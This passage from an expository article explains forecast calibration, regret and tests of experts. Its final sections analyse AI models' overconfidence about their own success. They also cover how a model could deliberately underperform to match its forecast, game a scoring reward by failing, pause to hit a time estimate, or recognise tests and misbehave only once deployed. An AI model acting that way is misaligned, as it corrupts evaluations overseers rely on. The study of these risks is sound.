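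This example relies on tiny differences between forecasts, none much larger than a tenth of a percentage point. If a little random noise affects each true probability, the conflict largely disappears. Qiao and Zhao construct a measure for this setting. It totals the surprise of all forecasts up to a cut, using the cut that makes this total largest, and again uses random halves of the record. Honest reporting is then within a modest factor of the best strategy, apart from a small additive term, and this factor grows very slowly as the noise shrinks.

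### Blurring the truth

An informed forecaster may also want something other than low error. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a forecaster who wants to influence a listener's actions. As long as the forecaster passes a calibration test, the listener takes the forecasts at face value. If the forecaster fails, the listener takes a default action and the forecaster incurs a penalty.

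Suppose an umbrella shop publishes the local weather forecast. On half the days the chance of rain is 80% and on the other half it is 20%, in random order, and the shop knows which is which. Customers buy umbrellas only if the forecast is at least 60%. Over 400 days, an honest shop sells umbrellas on about 200. The shop can do better by saying 60% on all the 80% days and on half of the 20% days:

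| Forecast | Days with an 80% chance | Days with a 20% chance | Expected wet days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 180 of 300 | 60% |
| 20% | 0 | 100 | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The shop now sells umbrellas on 300 days and is still calibrated. Customers who break even at 60% gain nothing on average from these purchases, but they would have gained by buying only on the 80% days.

Calibration limits how much the shop can misreport. By Dawid's theorem, the frequency of rain on the days with a given forecast approaches the average true probability on those days. A forecaster who wants to pass must therefore make each forecast equal the average of the true probabilities it replaces. Jain and Perchet show that this is the only restriction. The forecaster can produce any mean-preserving contraction of the honest forecasts, which is a pattern that merges honest forecasts into averages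 and leaves the overall average unchanged.

The shop could say 60% and 40% equally often, or 50% every day, but it could not say 90% on any substantial share of days. It could say 60% on at most three quarters of days, because the average chance of rain over any larger share would be below 60%. The shop could therefore sell umbrellas every day if customers bought at a forecast of 50%, but almost none if they needed a forecast of at least 85%.

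An uninformed shop could also pass, but it would have to forecast about 50% nearly every day, since it couldn't tell the two kinds of day apart. So it would sell hardly any umbrellas to customers who buy at 60%.

A harsher penalty for miscalibration doesn't stop the informed shop from gaining by blurring its forecasts. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, model a platform that gives a customer forecasts and is penalized when they differ from the truth. If the penalty is high, the platform can do as well as if it had publicly committed to a forecasting rule in advance. For the umbrella shop, the best such rule is the one in the table. The penalty makes the shop's blurred forecast of 60% credible. Without it, customers would have no reason to believe that forecast, because the shop would want to give it every day. Guo and Shmaya also find that the platform has an optimal strategy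 that, like the shop's, is calibrated and uses only two forecasts.

The blurring does raise the Brier score, from 0.16 to 0.22. The whole increase is in refinement, because the blurred forecasts sort wet days from dry ones less well. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. The tester would still need an honest, informed rival to see that 0.16 was possible. Foster and Hart also give a simple procedure for removing the calibration error from another forecaster's predictions without making the sorting worse. This procedure wouldn't help the shop's customers, because the shop's forecasts have no calibration error to remove and don't show which of the 60% days really had a 20% chance of rain.

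## What is a passed test worth to someone who acts on the forecasts?

As long as the umbrella shop stays calibrated, its customers can't do better than to take its forecasts at face value. This holds even if the forecasts come from someone who knows nothing about the weather, because the argument depends only on the record of forecasts and outcomes.

### Calibrated forecasts and regret

Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance worth $3, and getting wet without one costs $10. If the chance of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella at home costs $10 × *p* on average, so it is worth carrying when *p* is above 30%. Here is how someone who follows calibrated forecasts might fare over 100 days:

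| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Cost of carrying | Cost of not carrying | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 12 | $180 | $120 | Leaves it at home |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | $120 | $240 | Carries it |

In both rows the person chose the cheaper action, because they chose the best reply to the forecast and the forecast equals the frequency of rain on those days. They could not have saved money by carrying the umbrella on all the days they left it at home, or by leaving it at home on all the days they carried it. Economists call the most that someone could have saved by such replacements swap regret, and here it is zero.

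*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses a stricter version in which the replacement may depend on the forecast. For example, if the person carried the umbrella on both the 60% and the 90% days, the replacement might be to carry it only on the 90% days. Calibration rules out this kind of regret too.

If the forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, the person chooses wrongly only when the forecast and the frequency of rain lie on opposite sides of 30%. A wrong choice costs an average of $10 times the distance from the frequency to 30%, which is no more than $10 times the gap between forecast and frequency. Average regret is therefore at most $10 times the ECE, or 50 cents a day for an ECE of 5 points.

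The same calibrated forecasts protect people with different gains and losses, whether taking precautions breaks even for them at a 10% or an 80% chance. Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret under every bounded set of gains and losses. Miscalibration must therefore hurt somebody. For example, if it rains on 40% of the days with a 20% forecast, anyone who breaks even at 30% will leave the umbrella at home on those days, when taking it would have been better.

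A person can have no regret and still decide poorly, because regret measures only whether they made full use of the forecasts, and the forecasts may contain little information. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but doesn't tell followers which days will be wet. A follower pays $3 a day to carry an umbrella, while someone who knew the pattern would carry it only on rainy days and pay $1.50 a day on average.

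### Doing no harm

Someone who already knows the pattern would lose $1.50 a day by switching to the constant forecast, even though it is perfectly calibrated. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya look for a test that prevents such losses. Their decision maker has an initial theory and receives a new one that may be fabricated. They show that some test always accepts a true theory, but accepts a false one only when adopting it would not cause substantial harm.

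Olszewski and Peski state the guarantee more exactly in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*. The test gives its verdict after an infinite record, and an honest informed forecaster passes with probability one. Given a pass, the decision maker's expected payoff from following the new theory is at least as high as from following the initial one. This expectation uses the initial theory's probabilities, and the comparison holds in the limit as the decision maker becomes perfectly patient.

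One such test uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the new theory gave to the observed weather divided by the probability that the initial theory gave it. The forecaster passes unless this ratio shrinks to zero, which has no chance of happening if the new theory is true. If the initial theory is true, the forecaster can pass only if the two theories' forecasts converge, and then the decision maker ends up taking nearly the same actions as before. The forecaster who copies a benchmark and excludes one random history passes this test 99.9% of the time when the benchmark is the initial theory, but the copied forecasts barely change the decision maker's actions.

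The protection is only as good as the initial theory. Suppose the decision maker believes the chance of rain is 50% every day, the forecaster says 85%, and the truth is 70%. The ratio then grows by about 1% a day, so the forecaster passes. If the decision maker should cancel a picnic only when the chance of rain is above 80%, they would rightly go ahead under the initial theory but wrongly cancel every day if they followed the forecasts. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the initial theory gave zero probability to a long-run rain frequency of 70%.

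Echenique and Shmaya also consider a society of such decision makers, each with a different initial theory. Under some versions of the test, the society rejects most theories, whether true or false, while under others it accepts the true ones and rejects the false ones.

Sandroni (2014), in *At Least Do No Harm*, obtains a guarantee from a single outcome by using payment instead of a test. Informed forecasters honestly reveal their views, and uninformed ones report whatever the client already believed. Joshua Teitelbaum's review in Jotwell illustrates the contract with a company that wants to know the chance that the tax authority will disallow a deduction. Suppose the company's own estimate is 30%. It pays a fixed fee plus

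$1,000 × (squared error of 30% − squared error of the report)

An informed forecaster can't influence the first error and minimises the second by being honest. If the true chance is 60%, the honest report earns $90 on average on top of the fee. An uninformed forecaster who says 60% gains $330 if the authority disallows the deduction and loses $270 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, every report other than 30% loses money on average, even one drawn at random. An uninformed forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case will therefore repeat the company's 30%. The company then pays the fixed fee and learns nothing new, but it isn't misled.

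As Teitelbaum notes, the worst-case assumption is perhaps the strongest behind the result. A charlatan who has a hunch and cares about average earnings will report the hunch, as will someone who wrongly believes they are informed. The contract then recovers some money for the company but doesn't stop it from acting on bad advice.

For a long relationship, Olszewski and Peski propose judging the forecaster by the client's results. The client can't dismiss the forecaster during an initial grace period, whose length the forecaster chooses. After that, the client dismisses the forecaster for good once the average payoff, net of fees, falls below what the client's default actions would have earned. The grace period protects an informed forecaster from dismissal over early bad luck, and any losses during it don't affect the average over an infinitely long relationship. If the forecaster is informed,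 the client does almost as well as if there were no incentive problem. If not, the client's average payoff ends up at most slightly below the default, whatever the outcomes.

This works fully only for people who don't discount the future. No such menu of contracts exists for any fixed discount rate, but one does exist as the rate approaches zero, provided the client can stop using the forecaster and later start again.

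### Calibeating

An experienced forecaster may have real knowledge and still be miscalibrated. Switching to a strategy that guarantees calibration would mean ignoring that knowledge. Foster and Hart show that a second person, without knowing anything about the weather, can calibrate the first person's forecasts and keep the expertise in them. They call this calibeating, because the new forecasts beat the Brier score of the original ones by at least the original calibration score.

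Relabelling the forecasts in hindsight would remove the calibration score, but nobody knows the final frequencies until the record is complete, and they may drift. Foster and Hart's rule uses only the past:

new forecast = frequency of rain on earlier days with the same original forecast

The penalty for not knowing the final frequency is small. On the *i*-th day with a given original forecast, the new forecast is an average of *i* − 1 outcomes. Foster and Hart show that, added up over *n* such days, the squared errors exceed those of the best single number in hindsight by exactly

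Σ (1/*i*) × (outcome − new forecast)²

This is at most 1 + ln *n*. If the original forecaster uses 11 values, the new Brier score after 10,000 days is therefore within about 0.011 of the original refinement score, whatever the outcomes.

The rule uses only how the forecaster sorts the days, so the numbers themselves don't matter. A forecaster who says 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, yet the corrected forecasts are perfect from the second use of each forecast onwards. The result would be the same if the forecaster announced "red days" and "blue days" instead. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes the method as post-processing of forecasts that might come from a machine-learning model.

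With several forecasters, the rule uses the frequency on earlier days with the same combination of forecasts, and in the long run it calibeats all the forecasters at once. But it learns more slowly when there are more combinations, because each needs its own record.

A better Brier score doesn't always lead to better decisions. In an example from *Proper Calibeating*, the weather alternates between dry and wet, and the original forecaster says the same thing every day. The corrected forecast is then just the past frequency of rain. Someone who carries an umbrella at 50% or above has a miserable time:

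| Day | Corrected forecast | Umbrella | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (arbitrary) | Yes | Dry |
| 2 | 0% | No | Rain |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | Dry |
| 4 | 33% | No | Rain |
| 5 | 50% | Yes | Dry |
| 6 | 40% | No | Rain |

The pattern continues forever. The forecasts approach 50% and the Brier score approaches 0.25, as guaranteed. But the person makes the wrong choice every day, when always carrying the umbrella would have been right half the time.

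Foster and Hart show that the simple rule is safe under any scoring rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, a condition this sharp threshold doesn't meet. To cover everyone, the new forecasts must be accurate within every combination of old and new forecast. A forecaster can achieve this to any precision by randomising on a fine enough grid. People who follow the new forecasts then have almost no regret, and knowing the old forecasts as well would barely help them decide.

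### Passing tests as the goal

Foster and Vohra take Sandroni's theorem as evidence against the idea that anyone can verify a theory purely empirically. If a forecaster who knows nothing can pass every usable test, passing is no evidence of knowledge. But the theorem can also be read as useful to people who need forecasts, because some strategy will produce forecasts with the tested property whatever happens. On this reading, users should first choose tests for the properties that matter to them, then have a forecaster deliberately pass those tests.

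This is defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in *Defensive forecasting* in 2005. In its basic step, described earlier, the forecaster chooses a probability at which a sceptic's stake is zero. *Predictions as statements and decisions* shows that the forecaster doesn't need to know the sceptic's whole strategy, as long as the sceptic reveals each day's bet just before the forecast.

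To handle many tests at once, suppose the user lists *k* of them. Each test gives every day a weight between −1 and 1. The weight may depend on the season, the air pressure or anything else known that morning, and it may change continuously with the forecast. For each test *j*, the forecaster keeps a running total *S*ⱼ of weight × (outcome − forecast). The forecaster then looks for a forecast *p* at which

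Σ *S*ⱼ × *w*ⱼ(*p*) = 0

where *w*ⱼ(*p*) is the weight that test *j* would give the day. If the sum is positive for every *p*, the forecaster says 100%, and if it is negative for every *p*, 0%.

After the outcome *a*, the sum of the squared totals changes by

2(*a* − *p*) Σ *S*ⱼ*w*ⱼ(*p*) + (*a* − *p*)² Σ *w*ⱼ(*p*)²

The choice of *p* makes the first part zero or negative, and the second part is at most *k*, so after *T* days no total can exceed √(*kT*). With 100 tests and a million days, this limit is 10,000, so the average error on every test is at most one percentage point.

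Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, applies the method to a forecaster who hears several experts and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. The method works even if the experts adjust their advice to the forecaster's prediction, as long as the advice is a continuous function of that prediction.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* points out a close relationship between defensive forecasting and outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. Outcomes can be simulated from the forecasts, so that a day with a 30% forecast of rain is wet with probability 30%. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a given set of tests if each test accepts the real outcomes about as often as the simulated ones.

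Such a test is a weighted surprise in disguise. If it accepts a wet day with probability *A*(1) and a dry day with probability *A*(0), the average difference between its acceptance of the real outcome and of a simulated one is

(*A*(1) − *A*(0)) × (outcome − forecast)

So a defensive forecaster can pass a whole list of these tests, using *A*(1) − *A*(0) as the weight. One test might record whether a person who follows the forecasts gets wet. To keep the weight continuous, the person could choose at random when the forecast is very close to 30%. If the forecasts pass, this person will get wet about as often as the forecasts implied, and can plan for it.

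Forecasts can pass by being right on average in the ways the user thought to check, even if they are not the true probabilities. Tests that never separate weekends from weekdays therefore don't protect a person who cares about weekends.

### What an average leaves out

All the guarantees based on calibration concern averages over past rounds. An average regret of 50 cents a day over 10,000 days adds up to $5,000, and all of it could come from one day. A forecaster can also deceive someone once with little effect on the ECE, since changing one forecast out of 1,000 moves it by at most 0.2 percentage points. This limit holds even if a town used that forecast to decide whether to evacuate before a flood.

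Even when the forecaster is honest, a calibration test can miss costly errors in forecasts of rare events. Suppose someone forecasts a 0.1% chance of disaster on each of 1,000 days and no disaster happens. If the true chance was 0.3% each day, independently, there was still a 5% chance of seeing no disasters. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is far too small for most calibration tests to detect. But average regret can be as large as the ECE times the amount at stake, so if a disaster costs $1 million, this gap could cost up to $2,000 a day.

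Foster and Vohra describe how fund managers can exploit this problem by using derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding a risk of large losses. Common performance measures assume that returns follow a normal or lognormal distribution, and the returns from this strategy don't. They also cite a measure designed to resist such tricks. Only informed investors can raise their score on it by departing from a benchmark portfolio.

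The process may also change. Foster and Vohra distinguish calibration, which ensures that forecasts will agree with past outcomes, from merging, a stronger property that ensures they will agree with future ones. Suppose it rains on 10% of days for 1,000 days and on 50% of days after that, and a calibeater corrects a forecaster who says the same thing every day. After 100 days of the new climate, the corrected forecast has risen only to about 14%. Someone who breaks even at 30% will leave their umbrella at home for about the first 1,000 days of the wetter weather, at an extra cost of $2 a day. Over the full 2,000 days, the corrected forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.21, the same as a constant forecast of 30%. Although 30% was wrong in both climates, it was the best constant forecast in hindsight, and the calibeater's guarantee is only to match that forecast's score.

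## Can an AI model's stated chance of failure be trusted?

Someone who gives a programming task to an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, would like to know how likely the agent is to fail. They can ask the agent, and its answer is a probability forecast. A tester can compare many such forecasts with the results. Most studies ask for the chance of success, which is 100% minus the chance of failure. The ECE, AUROC and Brier score are the same for both.

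### Coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model wrote each solution, called a patch, and other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. Some read the code, without running or changing it, and made their estimate before the work began. Others reviewed the finished patch, with either neutral instructions or instructions to look for bugs.

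| Model | Tasks solved | Stated before starting | Stated after review | Stated after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average forecast is too high by at least 20 percentage points. The forecasts also barely separated successes from failures, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex's early forecasts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

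Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimated chance of success fell from 67% to 47%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 58% to 17%. The averages fell about as much on tasks that the models went on to solve, so the drop didn't identify the failures. Comparing the models' estimates didn't help either. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

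### Other tasks and newer models

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found the same bias in models released up to late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 1,140 short Python tasks, every model they tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. On 499 longer tasks, they asked ten models for a new estimate after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

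*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones in October 2026. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer's terminal, for instance to configure a server. Each model stated its chance of success from the task description alone and then made 32 separate attempts, enough for a good estimate of its true chance.

| Model | Success on TBLite | Stated minus actual | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Stated minus actual |
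|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both stated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. All three models stated lower chances on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell by more.

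Small models that run on phones and laptops can be far worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the model that Apple makes available to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8%. The ECE was 70 points, which implies that about 29% of the answers were right, and the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Asking Apple's model the same question five times and checking whether its answers agreed identified errors much better than its stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic problems.

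Newer frontier models also misjudge how long they will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents built on models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to predict their own running time. Most predictions were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take. Errors in predicting time don't show whether the same models are overconfident about succeeding.

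### Calibration from the base rate alone

Suppose a tester knows only that GPT-5.2-Codex solves about 35% of tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro, and forecasts 35% for every task. Like any constant forecast at the base rate, this has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its Brier score is the uncertainty term alone:

0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275

The table compares this constant forecast with the model's own forecasts.

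| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 35% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Before starting | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| After review | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| After looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The constant forecast has the best ECE and Brier score, although it gives every task the same probability. Constant forecasts would also beat the other two models' own forecasts on Brier score. For Gemini 3 Pro, a constant 22% scores 0.17, while the model's own forecasts scored no better than 0.51. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant 27% scores 0.20, while the model's own forecasts scored no better than 0.26.

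Kaddour and colleagues then corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's post-review forecasts with Platt scaling, which passes every forecast through a single S-shaped curve fitted to the outcomes. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the model achieved by looking for bugs. But a rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. When forecasts contain little information, the best curve is almost flat and moves them all close to the base rate. The near-perfect ECE therefore comes from the tester's data on how often the model succeeds, not from the model's ability to judge particular tasks.

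A simpler correction, subtracting the average excess from every forecast, shows how much information the forecasts add to the base rate. It lowers the Brier score by the square of the excess. For the forecasts made before starting, this is 0.35², or about 0.12, and the score falls from 0.33 to 0.21, slightly better than the constant forecast. For the forecasts made after review, the score falls only to about 0.25, still worse than the constant forecast. The early forecasts may contain some useful information, but with 35 successes their advantage could be luck.

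A model can also look calibrated by accident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that stated 85% to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, on every set of questions. It was right about 90% of the time on one set of common-sense questions, so it looked well calibrated there. On another set, HotpotQA, it was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37.

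### Training with a scoring rule

This model was overconfident even before its final round of training, with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, and that training gave it no reason to express doubt. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues instead subtract a Brier penalty:

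reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and *q* is the stated confidence. For any given answer, the best *q* is the true chance *p* that the answer is correct, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

The average score rises with *p*, the answer's chance of being correct, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with an 80% chance scores 0.64 on average, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.36.

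Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, having removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They compared several rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Brier penalty only, adjusting only the confidence and its explanation | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
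| Brier penalty only, adjusting the whole response | 0% | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |

The combined reward improved calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Its Brier score of 0.21 was lower (better) than the 0.24 of a constant 62% forecast, so the model learned more than its own base rate. In the third row, the model's forecasts were little better than a constant. The improvement weakened on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward gave an average ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with an average ECE of 0.46 when only correctness was rewarded.

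*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the idea to tasks with many steps, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house. At each step, the model states the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, and its reward depends on how well this matches the final result. In training on recorded attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three environments. In training on the model's own live attempts in the simulated house, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model succeeded as often as before.

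Step number and output length explain part of this gain. In the recorded attempts, a formula that used only these two quantities predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.8 or higher. After Hathidara removed their effect, the trained model's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81. The live experiments showed that the model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A model that has learned a base rate for each kind of task helps a user decide what to delegate, but it gives less warning when an attempt at a normally manageable task goes wrong.

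### When the forecaster produces the outcomes

In the last row of Damani and colleagues' table, a model is never right but has a perfect Brier score. It was trained with no reward for correctness, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers and state a confidence of 0%. The Brier score includes an uncertainty term, *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is how often the forecast event happens. A weather forecaster can't change how often it rains, but a model forecasting its own success can reduce this term to zero by failing every time.

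Rewarding correctness prevents deliberate failure only if the reward is large enough relative to the penalty for miscalibration. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero. Deliberate failure therefore earns more whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

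In a small experiment, Damani and colleagues found that a model can score well on calibration by giving answers that are sure to be wrong. The model was shown up to five random draws from five options, whose probabilities were hidden, and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. With log loss, it gave the invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time, so its accuracy and ECE were both zero. Log loss did not have this effect on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

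An outcome-producing forecaster need not fail every time. Consider a model that can solve 90% of tasks but states 60% and deliberately fails often enough to match:

| Strategy over 100 tasks | Stated chance | Tasks solved | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every time | 90% | About 90 | 0.09 |
| Underperform to match | 60% | 60 | 0.24 |
| Fail every time | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The underperforming model can be even better calibrated than the honest one. Over 100 tasks, luck alone produces an average gap of about 2.4 points between the honest model's stated and actual success rates. The underperforming model can deliberately fail every task after its 60th success and finish with a gap of zero. Foster and Vohra's uninformed forecaster needed many rounds and random forecasts to guarantee good calibration against any opponent, but the underperforming model can repeat one number because it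 chooses the outcomes.

A stricter calibration test doesn't help when a model fails on purpose. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each task it tries, but it tries only a random two thirds of tasks and deliberately fails the rest. Its overall chance of success on each task is then 60%, and if it forecasts 60%, it is reporting the true probability. Any test that passes truthful forecasters with high probability must therefore pass this model with high probability too, including the nonmanipulable tests of Dekel and Feinberg or Olszewski and Sandroni. The forecasts correctly describe the model's behavior, but a tester who reads them as a measure of its ability will underestimate that ability by 30 percentage points.

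The Brier score penalises the model for stating 60%, but it gives the best score for always failing. The combined reward favours honest effort, with an expected 0.81 for trying every time, 0.36 for underperforming and zero for always failing. This gives a model a reason to try only if it has nothing more valuable to gain by appearing weak.

Separating the forecast from the attempt also makes it harder for a model to match its results to its forecast. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the copy that wrote the patch didn't see the forecasts. Barkan and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the short Python tasks separately from the attempts. A copy that doesn't know the forecast can't aim for it, although two copies could still follow the same plan, such as always aiming for 60%.

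Agents already control some outcomes in this way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed, it appeared to finish early and then explicitly paused. An agent that forecast its own running time could make the forecast accurate by waiting.

### Forecasts that influence other people

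A model may also affect the outcome through people who read its forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study this case in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They call a forecast a fixed point if it equals the forecaster's own estimate of the chance once the forecast is public. In one of their examples, the chance of a bank run depends on the published forecast, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, so each would be correct if the forecaster announced it.

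Proper scoring rules generally don't reward fixed points. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task, but its users give it more time and help when it sounds confident. The true chance then ends up halfway between 60% and the stated figure, a simple case of the "drift" model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022). The only fixed point is 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the agent says 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the expected score is

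0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20

The agent is rewarded for exaggerating by 20 points, because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable. A calibration test over many tasks would detect this exaggeration, but not the deliberate failures described above.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, a tester can design a scoring rule whose best report is as close as desired to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the chance it produces. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. A fixed point always exists if the chance changes continuously with the forecast. Oakes's random weather has no fixed point because the chance of rain jumps when the forecast passes 50%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) mentions the name "prophet's dilemma"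 for a situation in which no forecast can be correct.

### A thousand clean tests

Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when the model controls the outcomes. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before 10,000 real uses. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write code with security holes once it is in use. The company releases the assistant only if every test is clean.

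Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes unsafe code 1% of the time, independently on each task. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An aligned assistant always passes, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from one half to less than 1 in 20,000.

This calculation considers only two possible failure rates, 0% and 1%. A strategic assistant could fail at a different rate. If it can't distinguish tests from real use, it has to choose one rate for both. Assuming that it gains only from unsafe code in real use, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which balances the risk of detection against the benefit. If it can recognise every test, it can avoid writing unsafe code until it is released.

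| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Probability of misalignment after a clean record | Unsafe results in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% rate | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | Up to 10,000 |

In the middle row, testing still helps the company because it catches most misaligned assistants and forces the others to behave well almost all the time. In the bottom row, the clean record does not change the probability.

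Even a modest chance that a misaligned assistant recognises tests makes clean results much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the company thinks that one misaligned assistant in ten would recognise every test and the other nine would follow the fixed 1% rate. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of misalignment is about 9%, nearly all of it from the kind that recognises tests, and another million clean tests would leave it at about 9%.

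An assistant may also be able to tell tests from real use only some of the time. Kovařík and colleagues describe an assistant that sometimes detects an unmistakable sign of real use. If such signs are common enough, it can behave well whenever it detects none, and more tests will never catch it. If unmistakable signs appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests real use, so the assistant may misbehave when it detects none, and additional realistic tests can catch it.

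A model that recognises tests could state a 60% chance of success, solve 60% of the test tasks, and then solve 90% of tasks in real use. Its calibration during testing would therefore not show its success rate there.

### Mistake or strategy?

The overconfidence in these studies is well documented for many models, most recently GLM-5.2, but it doesn't by itself show that the models misstate their chances on purpose. A model hiding its abilities would state a low chance of success. A model might instead exaggerate its chances to win users' trust, while acting on a more accurate private estimate.

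Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on the chances of success they state. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with a gain of $1 for success and a loss of $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances, which suggests that their optimism was genuine error. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half, although its stated chances of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this caution to risk aversion, but a model that expected to fail more often than it stated would behave the same way.

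Self-reports about misbehaviour are also inaccurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seem to have drawn on general knowledge about AI rather than special knowledge of themselves.

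The models were also biased in their own favour, giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This could be deliberate understatement or a habit from training. Blandfort and Pawar looked for concealed knowledge with a list experiment, which asks only how many items on a list are true, so that the respondent can admit to one without identifying it. They found nothing beyond what the models' direct answers had shown.

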